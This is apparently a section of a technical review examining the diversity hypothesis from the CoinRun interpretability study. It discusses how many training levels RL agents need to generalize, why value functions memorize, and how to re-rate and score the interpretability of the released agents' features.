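In image recognition, the variety of training examples can also matter more than their number. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two attributes of a picture, such as its shape and colour, then tested them on combinations missing from training. Even with four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy fell by 60 to 80% on new ones. Training on more of the possible combinations helped much more.

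Training on more combinations also changed what the networks represented. With fewer than about 10% of the combinations, the networks relied on spurious cues. In the middle range, a simple classifier could read both attributes from the activations. The activations came close to a sum of two parts, such as "red" plus "square" for a red square, only above about 75%. In such a network, the direction for red means the same thing whatever the shape, which is much of what one wants from an interpretable feature.

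If this carries over to CoinRun, "diverse enough" should mean the number of combinations of objects and surroundings the agent has seen. Adding levels increases both the number of examples and the number of combinations, so counting levels cannot show which one matters.

### What counts as interpretable?

A feature can look easier to interpret than it is. Hilton noted that the network often uses the feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" for platforms with no buzzsaws. The patches used to label it all contained buzzsaws, but they showed only its strongest responses. He made this point in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post describing what a CoinRun agent does when the coin is moved.

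The opposite mistake is to call a feature meaningless because the observer lacks the concept. Chess is a good test case because people have named so many of its concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They checked whether a simple formula could predict human concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, from the activations in each layer. For many concepts it could, at least in part. The predictions typically stopped improving after about the tenth of 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either selecting moves or computing features not on their list. The "mixtures" in the higher layers of the CoinRun agent could likewise be relations that nobody had named.

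In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer version of the chess study, the researchers used AlphaZero's activations to predict how Stockfish, a conventional chess program, would score a position. They then looked at the most extreme errors. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. The activations had apparently reflected the coming capture. Someone without the chess knowledge to see what the positions had in common would have mistaken these errors for noise.

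Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They searched for directions in the activations that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen plans from inferior ones, and kept those that helped another network learn and were expressed better in AlphaZero's own games than in human games. Four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying examples of these concepts, and in 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. This is only a proof of concept, because there were four players and they may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

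Even so, it creates a problem for the usual definition, which requires that a person be able to state a feature's meaning. Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only roughly, so these features don't meet that definition, yet the grandmasters seem to have learned to use some of them. Whether a feature is interpretable depends partly on who is examining it and how long they have studied it.

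*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* challenges a related assumption in much of the work on sparse autoencoders, that each feature they find will make sense to a person in isolation. The existence of many simple features is not strong evidence that all features are simple. The "if" direction of the diversity hypothesis faces the same difficulty, because diverse training could produce general features that people still don't recognize.

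### Which level of abstraction, and diverse compared with what?

The buzzsaw feature shows how hard it is to assign a feature to one level of abstraction. Buzzsaws appear in many places but always look the same, and the network may recognise them from just a few pixels, which would explain the buzzsaw it hallucinated. If the feature detects buzzsaws as objects, it is interpretable and supports the hypothesis, but if it detects only a colour pattern, it looks more like one of the memorized shortcuts the team found in the lower layers.

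After trying unsuccessfully to use more varied sprites, the team suggested that a lack of low-level diversity might make features harder to interpret at every level of abstraction.

Diversity also needs a standard of comparison. The team measured generalization against all the levels that CoinRun can generate. That works for layouts, but every CoinRun level has the same rules of motion, so these levels can't be used to measure how diverse the rules are. The team acknowledged that this would require a distribution over levels from a wider class of games, but they did not propose one. The choice of distribution matters because a hundred thousand CoinRun levels are a large sample of CoinRun layouts but cover only a tiny part of the range of possible platform games.

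Without a standard for how much diversity is enough, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. If a network's features are uninterpretable, a defender can always reply that its training was not diverse enough.

### Results that would count against it

A fair test would fix the measure of diversity before anyone looks at the features. Networks that regularly develop readable, relevant features from narrow training would then be evidence against "only if". Li and Webb found something close to this in a task where low diversity delayed the abstract feature but did not prevent it. Their models with 50 or 100 symbols first solved the task without the feature, but the flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after accuracy had levelled off.

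Networks that train on a broad distribution, generalize well and still rely on features that people cannot decipher would be evidence against the "if" part of the hypothesis. AlphaZero's later layers may be an example. But failing to decipher a feature is weak evidence unless researchers have searched thoroughly for an interpretation. They would also have to show that the features matter, for example by removing them and checking that performance falls.

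The explanation could fail even if both directions of the hypothesis hold. Suppose regularization closed the generalization gap for an agent trained on 100 levels without making the agent's features any easier to interpret. Diversity might still go together with interpretable features, but generalization would not be the reason.

### Questions the researchers left open

Hilton's team thought their results gave the hypothesis some support, but still considered it "highly unproven". They did not know whether it holds outside CoinRun or outside reinforcement learning, or whether anyone could predict how much diversity a network needs.

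They also speculated that big enough networks might develop interpretable features without diversity, through double descent. In double descent, performance on unseen data gets worse as networks become just large enough to fit their training data exactly, then improves again as they grow further. If more general features cause this later improvement, size could sometimes substitute for diversity.

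The hypothesis only concerns when interpretable features arise. It leaves open what happens to the hard-to-interpret features that tend to arise when diversity is absent, which the team called "non-diverse features". More varied training might eliminate them, or they might persist alongside the interpretable ones. The team wondered whether they were linked to "non-robust features", which other researchers had proposed as an explanation for adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes.

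The buzzsaw edit gives some reason to think that non-diverse features may persist, since the agent could still detect some buzzsaws after the team removed the direction they could interpret. If such features are common in well-trained networks, researchers could find an interpretable feature for every object on the screen and still miss much of what guides the agent.

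## How many training levels does an agent need before it generalizes?

In CoinRun, an agent needs several thousand training levels before it plays new levels nearly as well as familiar ones. In some other games it needs tens of thousands. These figures are the main evidence that diversity leads to generalization, which is the first step in the argument for the diversity hypothesis. The number of levels needed also depends heavily on the network and the training method, so diversity is not the only thing that helps an agent generalize.

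### The curves for CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, where almost every game was a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps. The researchers ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. They used both Nature-CNN, a network with three convolutional layers that is common in Atari research, and IMPALA, the deeper network that Hilton's team later simplified. The table gives the average percentage of levels completed.

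| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
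| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on its architecture, even within one game. With IMPALA, the generalization gap shrinks from 33 percentage points at 100 levels to 2 at 4,000, while with Nature-CNN it is still 12 points at 4,000. IMPALA trained on 2,000 levels does slightly better on new levels than Nature-CNN trained on an unlimited number.

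Hilton's team made the same measurement with their own network in *Understanding RL Vision*, the 2020 study that proposed the diversity hypothesis. They trained two agents for each number of levels, and all completed more than 99% of their training levels. After training on 100 levels, the two agents completed 62% and 64% of new ones. The figures were about 74% after 1,000 levels, 90% after 3,000, 97.5% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 100,000. The agents' features became easier to interpret over much the same range. These scores count how often an agent reaches the coin, which it could also do by always heading right.

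Cobbe and colleagues trained all their agents for the same number of timesteps, so more experience cannot explain the improvement. An agent with a small set of levels played each one more often, while the agent with an unlimited supply played roughly 2 million levels, most of them once.

Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (*Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, 2023) separated variety from quantity in a different task, answering questions about pictures of coloured blocks. They removed one combination of attributes, such as rubber cylinders, from all the training pictures and questions, then compared the network's accuracy on that combination with its accuracy on familiar ones. More training examples raised accuracy overall, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations settled at 5 to 6 percentage points.

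The number of combinations did affect the difference. It settled at 7 to 14 points for pairs of attributes with only six possible combinations, and was close to zero for pairs with 16 or more. Some attributes might just be easier to learn, so the researchers also varied the number of colour and shape combinations directly, and found the same trend.

The variety of training data can also matter more than its quality. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), agents that learned partly by imitating recorded games generalized better with varied recordings than with near-perfect ones.

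### Other games

The number of levels an agent needs varies a lot between games. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents to navigate random mazes while seeing only the nearest part. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and took more than 64,000 to disappear. These agents needed memory to explore well, which may have made generalizing harder.

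In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 16 games, training each agent for 200 million timesteps on a set of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

In many of these games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. In most of machine learning they fall, because a larger training set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level:

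| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

They suggest that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, in which the agent learns skills on easy levels that help it with harder ones. The dip may occur because 1,600 levels are too many to memorize well but too few to teach general skills. If so, general features eventually produce higher scores than memorization, even on the training levels. This fits the reasoning behind the diversity hypothesis, which holds that networks develop general features when training rewards those features.

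Another experiment shows how misleading a training score can be. Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in a fixed order instead of drawing a random level for each game. The agent started with the first level, moved on to the next whenever it succeeded, and went back to the beginning when it failed. This resembles how researchers usually train agents on Atari games. The agents rarely got past the 20th level, but in most of the games they became competent at the first several, and their scores rose as if they were learning to play. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

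### How an agent memorizes a level

An agent can memorize a level without storing a map of it if something on the screen changes predictably as the level goes on. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agent trained on 47 levels and earned rewards for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of the picture that most affect an agent's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. The background scrolls left as the character advances, so it also indicates progress.

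Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it reached the same training score as one that saw the whole game. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, scores on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real. They call the problem observational overfitting, meaning that the agent relies on parts of the picture unrelated to how the game works.

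They analysed the problem with a linear model, and a version of it with only one number shows why variety helps. Suppose the right action is a number $s$, which the agent can work out from the objects on the screen. The background happens to show a second number, $b$, which equals $s$ on this level. The agent computes its action as a mixture of the two:

$$a = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)\, b$$

Because $b = s$, the action is right for every $\alpha$, so the reward does not favor any value of $\alpha$. In a second level where the background runs the other way, $b = -s$ and the same rule gives $a = (2\alpha - 1)s$, which is right only if $\alpha = 1$. With both levels in the training set, the agent has to ignore the background.

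Unlike this linear rule, a neural network can recognise which level it is in and apply a different rule in each. This works well with 100 levels, but the network has to store more as the number of levels grows.

An agent that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the objects that matter. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) check for this by freezing the layers that extract features from the image and using the test levels to retrain only the layers that choose actions. If performance recovers, the agent had already learned the useful features but was using them badly; otherwise, the features were missing.

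They tried this on small mazes where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. During training, the colour of the key and door revealed which of three positions the door was in. In the test mazes, both were always grey. The table shows how far each agent fell short of the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent could see | Total shortfall | Recovered by retraining | Due to missing features |
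|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Everything except colours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except the door | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The agent that saw everything had learned mostly the right features, but also some irrelevant ones that hurt its performance when the colour changed. The agent that could not see the door had learned to use colour instead, and retraining helped it much less. The results varied a lot between runs, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

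The CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels could be in either situation. If it resembles the first agent, it may have a buzzsaw feature that is hard to find among the features for scenery. One could test this by freezing its layers up to 2b and retraining the rest on new levels.

### Why the value function memorizes more than the policy

The value function of that 100-level agent rose smoothly through each level, as if it were computed from the number of timesteps left. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) explain in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* why value functions are especially prone to this.

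One paper compares two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game. Both begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and in both the agent should move right. But the first level has a black background and takes the agent 24 timesteps, while the second has a blue background and takes 50. With a final reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screen is worth $10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76$ in the first level and $10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$ in the second. The policy can treat the two screens as identical, but an accurate value function must give them different values, and the background colour is an easy way to distinguish them. An agent trained on 200 levels did give the level with the black background a higher value.

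Raileanu and Fergus also tracked agents' value estimates through a whole Ninja level. The estimates of the agent trained on 200 levels rose in nearly a straight line, as the true value does, but those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In Plunder and Maze, they trained agents on 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, but their value estimates were less accurate at the end of training.

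This correlation does not prove that memorized values harm the policy, because having more levels makes values harder to predict anyway. In a standard PPO agent, the policy and the value function share nearly all their layers, so features learned for one are also available to the other. Raileanu and Fergus got better evidence by giving each its own network. They expected the policy network to learn poorly from the sparse and noisy feedback on its actions alone, so they also trained it to predict the advantage of each action. Unlike the value, the advantage depends little on how much of the level is left.

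Trained on the same 200 levels per game, this agent scored 31% higher than PPO across Procgen on training levels and 62% higher on new ones. A second version added a small network to predict which of two screens came first in a game, and the policy network learned to make this impossible. This version scored 64% higher than PPO on new levels. The separate value network still seemed to track the number of timesteps left, but this no longer affected the policy's features.

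*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) measures how much an agent's features reveal about which level it is in. It uses the mutual information $I(Z;L)$ between the features $Z$ and the training level $L$, which is how much seeing the features reduces uncertainty about the level. With 100 equally common levels, the uncertainty starts at $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If the features narrow the choice to ten levels, $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ remains, so the mutual information is also about 2.3.

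When Garcin and colleagues split PPO into separate policy and value networks, the policy network's features contained 20% less information about the level than a shared network's features, and the value network's contained 35% more. To explain the difference, they describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the future reward also depends on how many parts are left, which varies by level.

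They also derived an upper limit on the generalization gap from this measure:

$$\mathrm{GenGap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $Z$ stands for the policy's features, and $D$ is twice the largest possible value. If the reward for reaching the coin in CoinRun is 1, then $D = 2$. An agent that can identify each of 100 levels perfectly has a gap of at most 61 percentage points. If its features only narrow the choice to ten levels, the limit is 43 points. With 10,000 levels, the gap is at most 9 points even with perfect identification. The real gaps in CoinRun are well below these limits, but the formula shows that adding levels and removing information about the level from the policy's features are separate ways to reduce overfitting.

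The second way has a limit, because even perfectly general features reveal something about the level when some levels contain more of what those features detect. For example, a perfectly general buzzsaw detector would be active more often in a CoinRun level full of buzzsaws.

The two teams disagree about why separate networks help. Raileanu and Fergus thought predicting the advantage was essential. Garcin and colleagues found that PPO improved without it, and that adding it made no noticeable difference to performance.

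Either way, the difference between value and policy matters for interpreting the original CoinRun study, because Hilton's team looked for features by attributing the value function, the part of the agent that memorization helps most. The features the 100-level agent used to choose actions may have been less specific to its training levels, although the value function and policy share layers, which makes their features hard to separate.

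### Better generalization from the same levels

Cobbe and colleagues also kept the number of CoinRun levels at 500 and tried to improve generalization in other ways, using the IMPALA network. Four of the methods are standard in image recognition:

- L2 regularization adds a penalty that grows with the square of each weight, so the network keeps a large weight only if it helps enough.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step.
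- Batch normalization rescales the activations in each layer using their average and spread over the current batch of screens.
- Data augmentation alters the pictures, in this case by covering parts of each screen with randomly coloured rectangles.

All four methods reduced overfitting, though dropout helped less than L2 regularization. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than using the best of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

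Randomness helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave the agent a larger bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Both probably work because an agent that keeps getting pushed off its usual route cannot rely on a memorized sequence of moves. But Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which random starting points and randomly repeated actions often failed to stop agents from memorizing.

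The choice of network also matters, and not only because networks differ in their number of weights. According to Song and colleagues, Nature-CNN has about 600,000 weights and IMPALA about 622,000, yet with 4,000 training levels IMPALA completes 96% of new levels and Nature-CNN 78%. Song and colleagues also trained 16 networks, most designed for image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen got a perfect training score after rounding, but their scores on new levels ranged from 3 to 6.5 out of 10.

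Larger networks memorized less in a test by Song and colleagues, where the picture contained only the part that differs between levels, so an agent could succeed only by memorizing. Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorize even two. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues made IMPALA two and four times as wide, and the wider networks generalized better from 500 levels. This gives some support to the suggestion by Hilton's team that size could sometimes substitute for diversity, at least for generalization.

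More recent work on Procgen offers further ways to improve generalization without adding levels. Garcin and colleagues found that two separate networks outperformed a single shared network that had four times as many weights. Data augmentation improved scores on both training and new levels for all three training methods they tried. Periodically training the policy's features to predict values helped only when each round used a large and varied collection of screens, so variety within the training data matters as well as the number of levels.

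Training for longer can widen the generalization gap. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure*, trained agents on 200 levels of several Procgen games and compared their scores with those of random play. After 8 million timesteps, the CoinRun agents had almost no gap because they had not yet learned enough to overfit. They completed only 57% of new levels, against 33% for random play. In Heist, agents trained for 25 million timesteps scored 6.9 on their training levels and 3.0 on new ones, where random play scores 3.2, so what they had learned made no measurable difference on new levels. Keshari also ran more copies of the game in parallel for the longer training, so the comparison with shorter training is not exact.

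Scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions during the test. The same CoinRun agents completed 57% of new levels when they drew actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and 36% when they always took the most probable action. Keshari checked the code behind 11 earlier Procgen projects that tested agents on new levels. All 11 drew actions at random, but nine did not set this explicitly in their test code. Small differences between studies may therefore reflect the test procedure as much as the training.

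### Using these agents to test the diversity hypothesis

Training agents to generalize better from the same 500 levels could show whether features become interpretable because training is varied or because the agent generalizes. Random actions and coloured rectangles change the screens the agent sees, so they arguably make training more varied. L2 regularization and batch normalization act on the network instead, so they suit this test better.

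The experiment would need four kinds of agent:

| Training levels | Without regularization | With regularization |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Memorizes many levels | Generalizes better from the same levels |
| Unlimited | Generalizes well | Generalizes well, with no gap to close |

If generalization makes features interpretable, regularization should help in the first row and make little difference in the second. If it helps in both rows, it may be making features easier to read in some way other than improving generalization, such as by leaving fewer channels active. Regularization did not completely close the gap at 500 levels, so any effect on the features may be small, and detecting it would take many agents and careful ratings.

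A second test could compare the two networks within one of Raileanu and Fergus's agents. The policy network and the value network learn from the same levels, but the policy network generalizes while the value network appears to memorize. If generalization makes features interpretable, the policy network's features should be easier to understand. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to attribute the policy or the advantage for the policy network and the value function for the value network. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

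## Do features become more interpretable as the number of levels grows?

Features became more interpretable as the number of levels grew in the only experiment that has measured this. Hilton's team trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels, and two researchers rated how interpretable each agent's features were. The average rating was between 13% and 20% for agents trained on up to 1,000 levels, and about 84% for those trained on 30,000 or more. That difference is too large to be due to chance. It is less clear what the ratings measured, because the raters could partly guess which agents had trained on few levels, and they gave features lower ratings for responding to scenery.

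### The experiment

The team's first 100-level agent appeared to count timesteps with the help of background objects. To see how far this depended on the number of levels, the team trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes, 14 in all, and tested each on 10,000 draws from its training levels and 10,000 from all the levels CoinRun can generate. The percentages of levels completed were:

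| Training levels | Agent 1, training levels | Agent 2, training levels | Agent 1, new levels | Agent 2, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96 | 99.97 | 61.81 | 64.13 |
| 300 | 99.82 | 99.86 | 66.95 | 67.64 |
| 1,000 | 99.67 | 99.70 | 74.93 | 73.46 |
| 3,000 | 99.65 | 99.46 | 89.87 | 90.36 |
| 10,000 | 99.47 | 99.39 | 97.53 | 97.44 |
| 30,000 | 99.55 | 99.50 | 98.66 | 98.89 |
| 100,000 | 99.57 | 99.37 | 99.25 | 99.35 |

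The interface picked out eight features for each agent. Two researchers rated them independently, without being told the number of levels. They judged each feature on its consistency and on whether its effect on the value function made sense. The ratings, in percent, were:

| Training levels | Researcher 1, agent 1 | Researcher 2, agent 1 | Researcher 1, agent 2 | Researcher 2, agent 2 | Average |
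|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5 | 8.75 | 15 | 3.75 | 20 |
| 300 | 22.5 | 8.75 | 13.75 | 6.25 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 11.25 | 10 | 15 | 21.25 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 45 | 26.25 | 23.75 | 45 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 72.5 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 83.75 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 91.25 | 70 | 96.25 | 77.5 | 84 |

### What a rating of 35% means

The team described these figures as the percentage of features that were interpretable, which suggests a count. But with eight features, a count can only give multiples of 12.5%, and only one of the 28 ratings, 75%, is such a multiple. All 28 are multiples of 1.25%, or one-eightieth. Marking each feature out of ten and adding up the marks would give these steps (52.5% would be 42 marks out of 80), as would making ten yes-or-no judgements per feature.

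The 35% average at 3,000 levels could therefore mean that about three of the eight features were clear, or that all eight were rather unclear. Averages over eight features cannot show whether features become interpretable one at a time as the number of levels grows or all become gradually clearer together.

### Where the rise happens

The overall upward trend is unlikely to be due to chance. All 12 ratings of agents trained on 10,000 or more levels are higher than all 12 ratings of agents trained on 1,000 or fewer, although the lowest rating in the first group (53.75%) is only just above the highest in the second (52.5%). If the size of the training set made no difference to the ratings, the six agents trained on more levels would all outrank the other six about once in 924 times.

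Completion rates on new levels improve most between 1,000 and 3,000 levels, and the ratings improve most between 3,000 and 10,000. This looks like a delay, but it depends on how one measures generalization. Near 100%, a gain of a few points can remove most of the remaining failures, so it makes sense to look at the failures instead:

| Increase in training levels | Failures on new levels | Failures divided by | Change in average rating |
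|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | 37.0% to 32.7% | 1.1 | −7 points |
| 300 to 1,000 | 32.7% to 25.8% | 1.3 | +2 |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | 25.8% to 9.9% | 2.6 | +21 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | 9.9% to 2.5% | 3.9 | +33 |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | 2.5% to 1.2% | 2.1 | +17 |
| 30,000 to 100,000 | 1.2% to 0.7% | 1.8 | −1 |

Measured this way, the ratings rise fastest where the failures fall fastest.

The first two rows fit poorly with the idea that generalization makes features interpretable. Agents trained on 1,000 levels complete 11 percentage points more of the new levels than agents trained on 100, but their average rating is no higher. This comparison depends heavily on one rating, though. Researcher 1 gave one of the 100-level agents 52.5%, while researcher 2 gave the same agent 8.75%. Without the 52.5% rating, the average at 100 levels would be 9%, and the averages would rise slightly, from 9% to 13% to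 14%. The researchers also disagree on the direction of the change between 100 and 1,000 levels. Averaged over both agents, researcher 1's ratings fall from 34% to 13%, while researcher 2's rise from 6% to 16%.

If ratings really are flat in this range, this may be because the researchers judged features by the value function, which is more prone to memorization than the policy. At 1,000 levels, the policy may have started to use general features while the value function still mostly tracked the timesteps left. In that case, ratings based on the policy should start to rise at a smaller number of levels.

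### Levels or generalization?

The averages can't show whether the ratings follow the number of training levels or the agents' ability to generalize, because average completion of new levels rises from each of the seven training-set sizes to the next.

Comparing the two agents at each size avoids this problem, since both had the same number of training levels. If generalization itself improves interpretability, the agent that completes more new levels should tend to have the higher rating. It does at three of the seven sizes, which is no better than chance. At 100 and 1,000 levels, the only sizes where the two agents' completion rates differ by more than a percentage point, the agent that generalizes better has the lower average rating.

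This is weak evidence against the link, because the ratings are too noisy for such fine comparisons. The two researchers' ratings of the same agent differ by 17 points on average. Their ratings correlate well across all 14 agents, at 0.83, but most of that correlation comes from the difference between small and large training sets. When two agents have training sets of the same size, the researchers' ratings agree on which has the more interpretable features at only four of the seven sizes.

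### What could have biased the ratings

Hilton's team pointed out two flaws and called the results "primarily illustrative". One flaw was that the blinding was incomplete. The interface showed a graph of the value function, and a smooth graph suggests that the agent has memorized a small set of levels. A rater who expected such agents to have poor features could have marked them down unintentionally. This is the more worrying flaw because the bias would favour the hypothesis. Still, the raters did not judge by the graph alone. If they had, researcher 1 would be unlikely to have given a 100-level agent 52.5%.

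The other flaw was that the researchers found the ratings tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Noisy results fluctuate as they come in, so stopping when they look convincing tends to exaggerate an effect. That could matter for the small differences at either end of the table, but it seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 70 points.

The experiment's biggest limitation is probably that the ratings partly measure generalization itself, because the raters marked features down for responding to background objects. Perfect blinding would not fix this. The published figures also combine consistency and relevance in one rating, so low ratings at 100 levels could mean that the features were inconsistent, or that they were easy to describe but irrelevant.

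The fixed number of features may also disadvantage memorizing agents. An agent that recognises hundreds of landmarks has to represent them in 32 channels, and eight directions may capture little of what it relies on. The interface shows the attribution that its directions miss, but the team did not report how large it was for each agent.

All 14 agents also play the same game and use the same simplified network design. With only two agents per size, it is hard to tell how much the results vary between training runs.

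### No repetition so far

No one seems to have published a replication or reanalysis of the experiment, although the team released the code, the agents' weights and the interfaces the raters used. As of January 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 22 copies of the code made by other developers and no changes to the original since April 2023.

Researchers who followed up on the CoinRun work mostly studied other questions. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks, calls CoinRun a promising place to start, but suggests using it to predict when an agent will pursue the wrong goal. Its reinforcement learning problems don't include repeating the experiment with different numbers of levels. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents attend to in procedurally generated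 games, but compared five kinds of agent instead of different training sets.

### Rating the same agents again

The easiest improvement would be to rate the 14 released agents again, using a test that reveals nothing about the value function. Paulo and Belrose developed a suitable test for language models in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026). The rater sees four examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. A rater who guesses will be right 20% of the time. The rater never has to put the feature's meaning into words, so a feature can score well even if nobody has a name for it.

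On 105 features, the two researchers found the intruder 64% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, gave the features similar scores (rank correlation 0.83). A model could complete a number of trials fixed in advance, without boredom cutting them short. Paulo and Belrose also took examples from the whole range of a feature's activations, from weak to strong. This sampling is necessary for CoinRun because a label based only on the strongest activations can be wrong about weaker ones, as with the feature for "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

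*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a similar test for pictures, in which crowd workers chose which of two images activated a unit more strongly. Thirty people judged each unit. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the cost of such a study at $12,000 and replaces the people with a model. Its method works for any direction in a layer as well as for single units, so it could handle the directions from NMF. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, also report an automatic score that correlates well with human judgements. These methods were developed on networks for ordinary images, so someone would first have to check them against human ratings on CoinRun's small, blurry screens.

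For CoinRun, the raters would see patches of screen, and the results would depend heavily on which levels the patches came from. On the training levels of an agent trained on 100 levels, a landmark detector would produce four pictures of the same hill, and the intruder would be obvious. On new levels, the same detector might respond to many different things. The test should therefore use both training levels and new ones, with no more than one patch from each level so that near-identical pictures don't make it too easy.

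If the memorizing agents scored well on their training levels and badly on new ones, their features would be readable but specific to the training levels, and the low ratings in 2020 would be due in large part to the rule about background objects. If the agents scored badly on both, the original description of these features as hard to interpret would be much better supported.

Raters would also need a separate measure of how specific each feature is, so that they do not count generality as part of readability. The information measure that Garcin and colleagues applied to whole networks could be used to measure how much a single feature's activation reveals about which level the agent is in. A landmark detector would reveal a lot and a buzzsaw detector little. Because the measure can grow with the number of levels, it should be computed over the same number for each agent, say 100. One could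 then plot readability against specificity for each feature, without either score depending on the other by definition.

### Scoring features against the game

CoinRun offers something that collections of photographs usually lack: the program that draws the screen knows where every object is. A researcher could use this to check a feature without any raters. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* does this kind of scoring for an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, using the F1 score:

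$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of a feature's responses that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of objects that the feature finds. If a feature responds at 100 positions, 90 of which contain a buzzsaw, and there are 150 buzzsaw positions overall, then $P = 0.9$, $R = 0.6$ and $F_1 = 0.72$. The patches with the strongest responses give some evidence about precision, but they leave out the 60 buzzsaw positions that the feature missed.

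In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), single channels matched or beat sparse autoencoder features. For features that represent the agent's actions, the channels' F1 scores were 5.9% higher on average. The CoinRun directions were also nearly single channels, so a new study could score all 32 channels in layer 2b instead of choosing eight directions.

Scoring features one at a time doesn't show how much of the agent's behaviour the good features account for. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about an agent that sorts shapes into buckets, also measures coverage. It keeps the features that meet a minimum precision and calculates what share of the decisions involving a concept those features cover. In CoinRun, the equivalent would be the share of all buzzsaws on the screen that at least one precise buzzsaw feature detects.

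All these scores rely on a list of concepts drawn up beforehand, so they would miss a feature for something not on the list. The intruder test can detect such features, so it is worth running both.

### Testing whether the features matter

A feature can track buzzsaws without affecting anything the agent does. The original study tested two features of its main agent by removing them and counting deaths, and the same test could be run on all eight features of all 14 agents. Playing 10,000 games for each of the 112 features, at about 100 timesteps per game, would take about 112 million timesteps, less than 6% of the number used to train the main agent.

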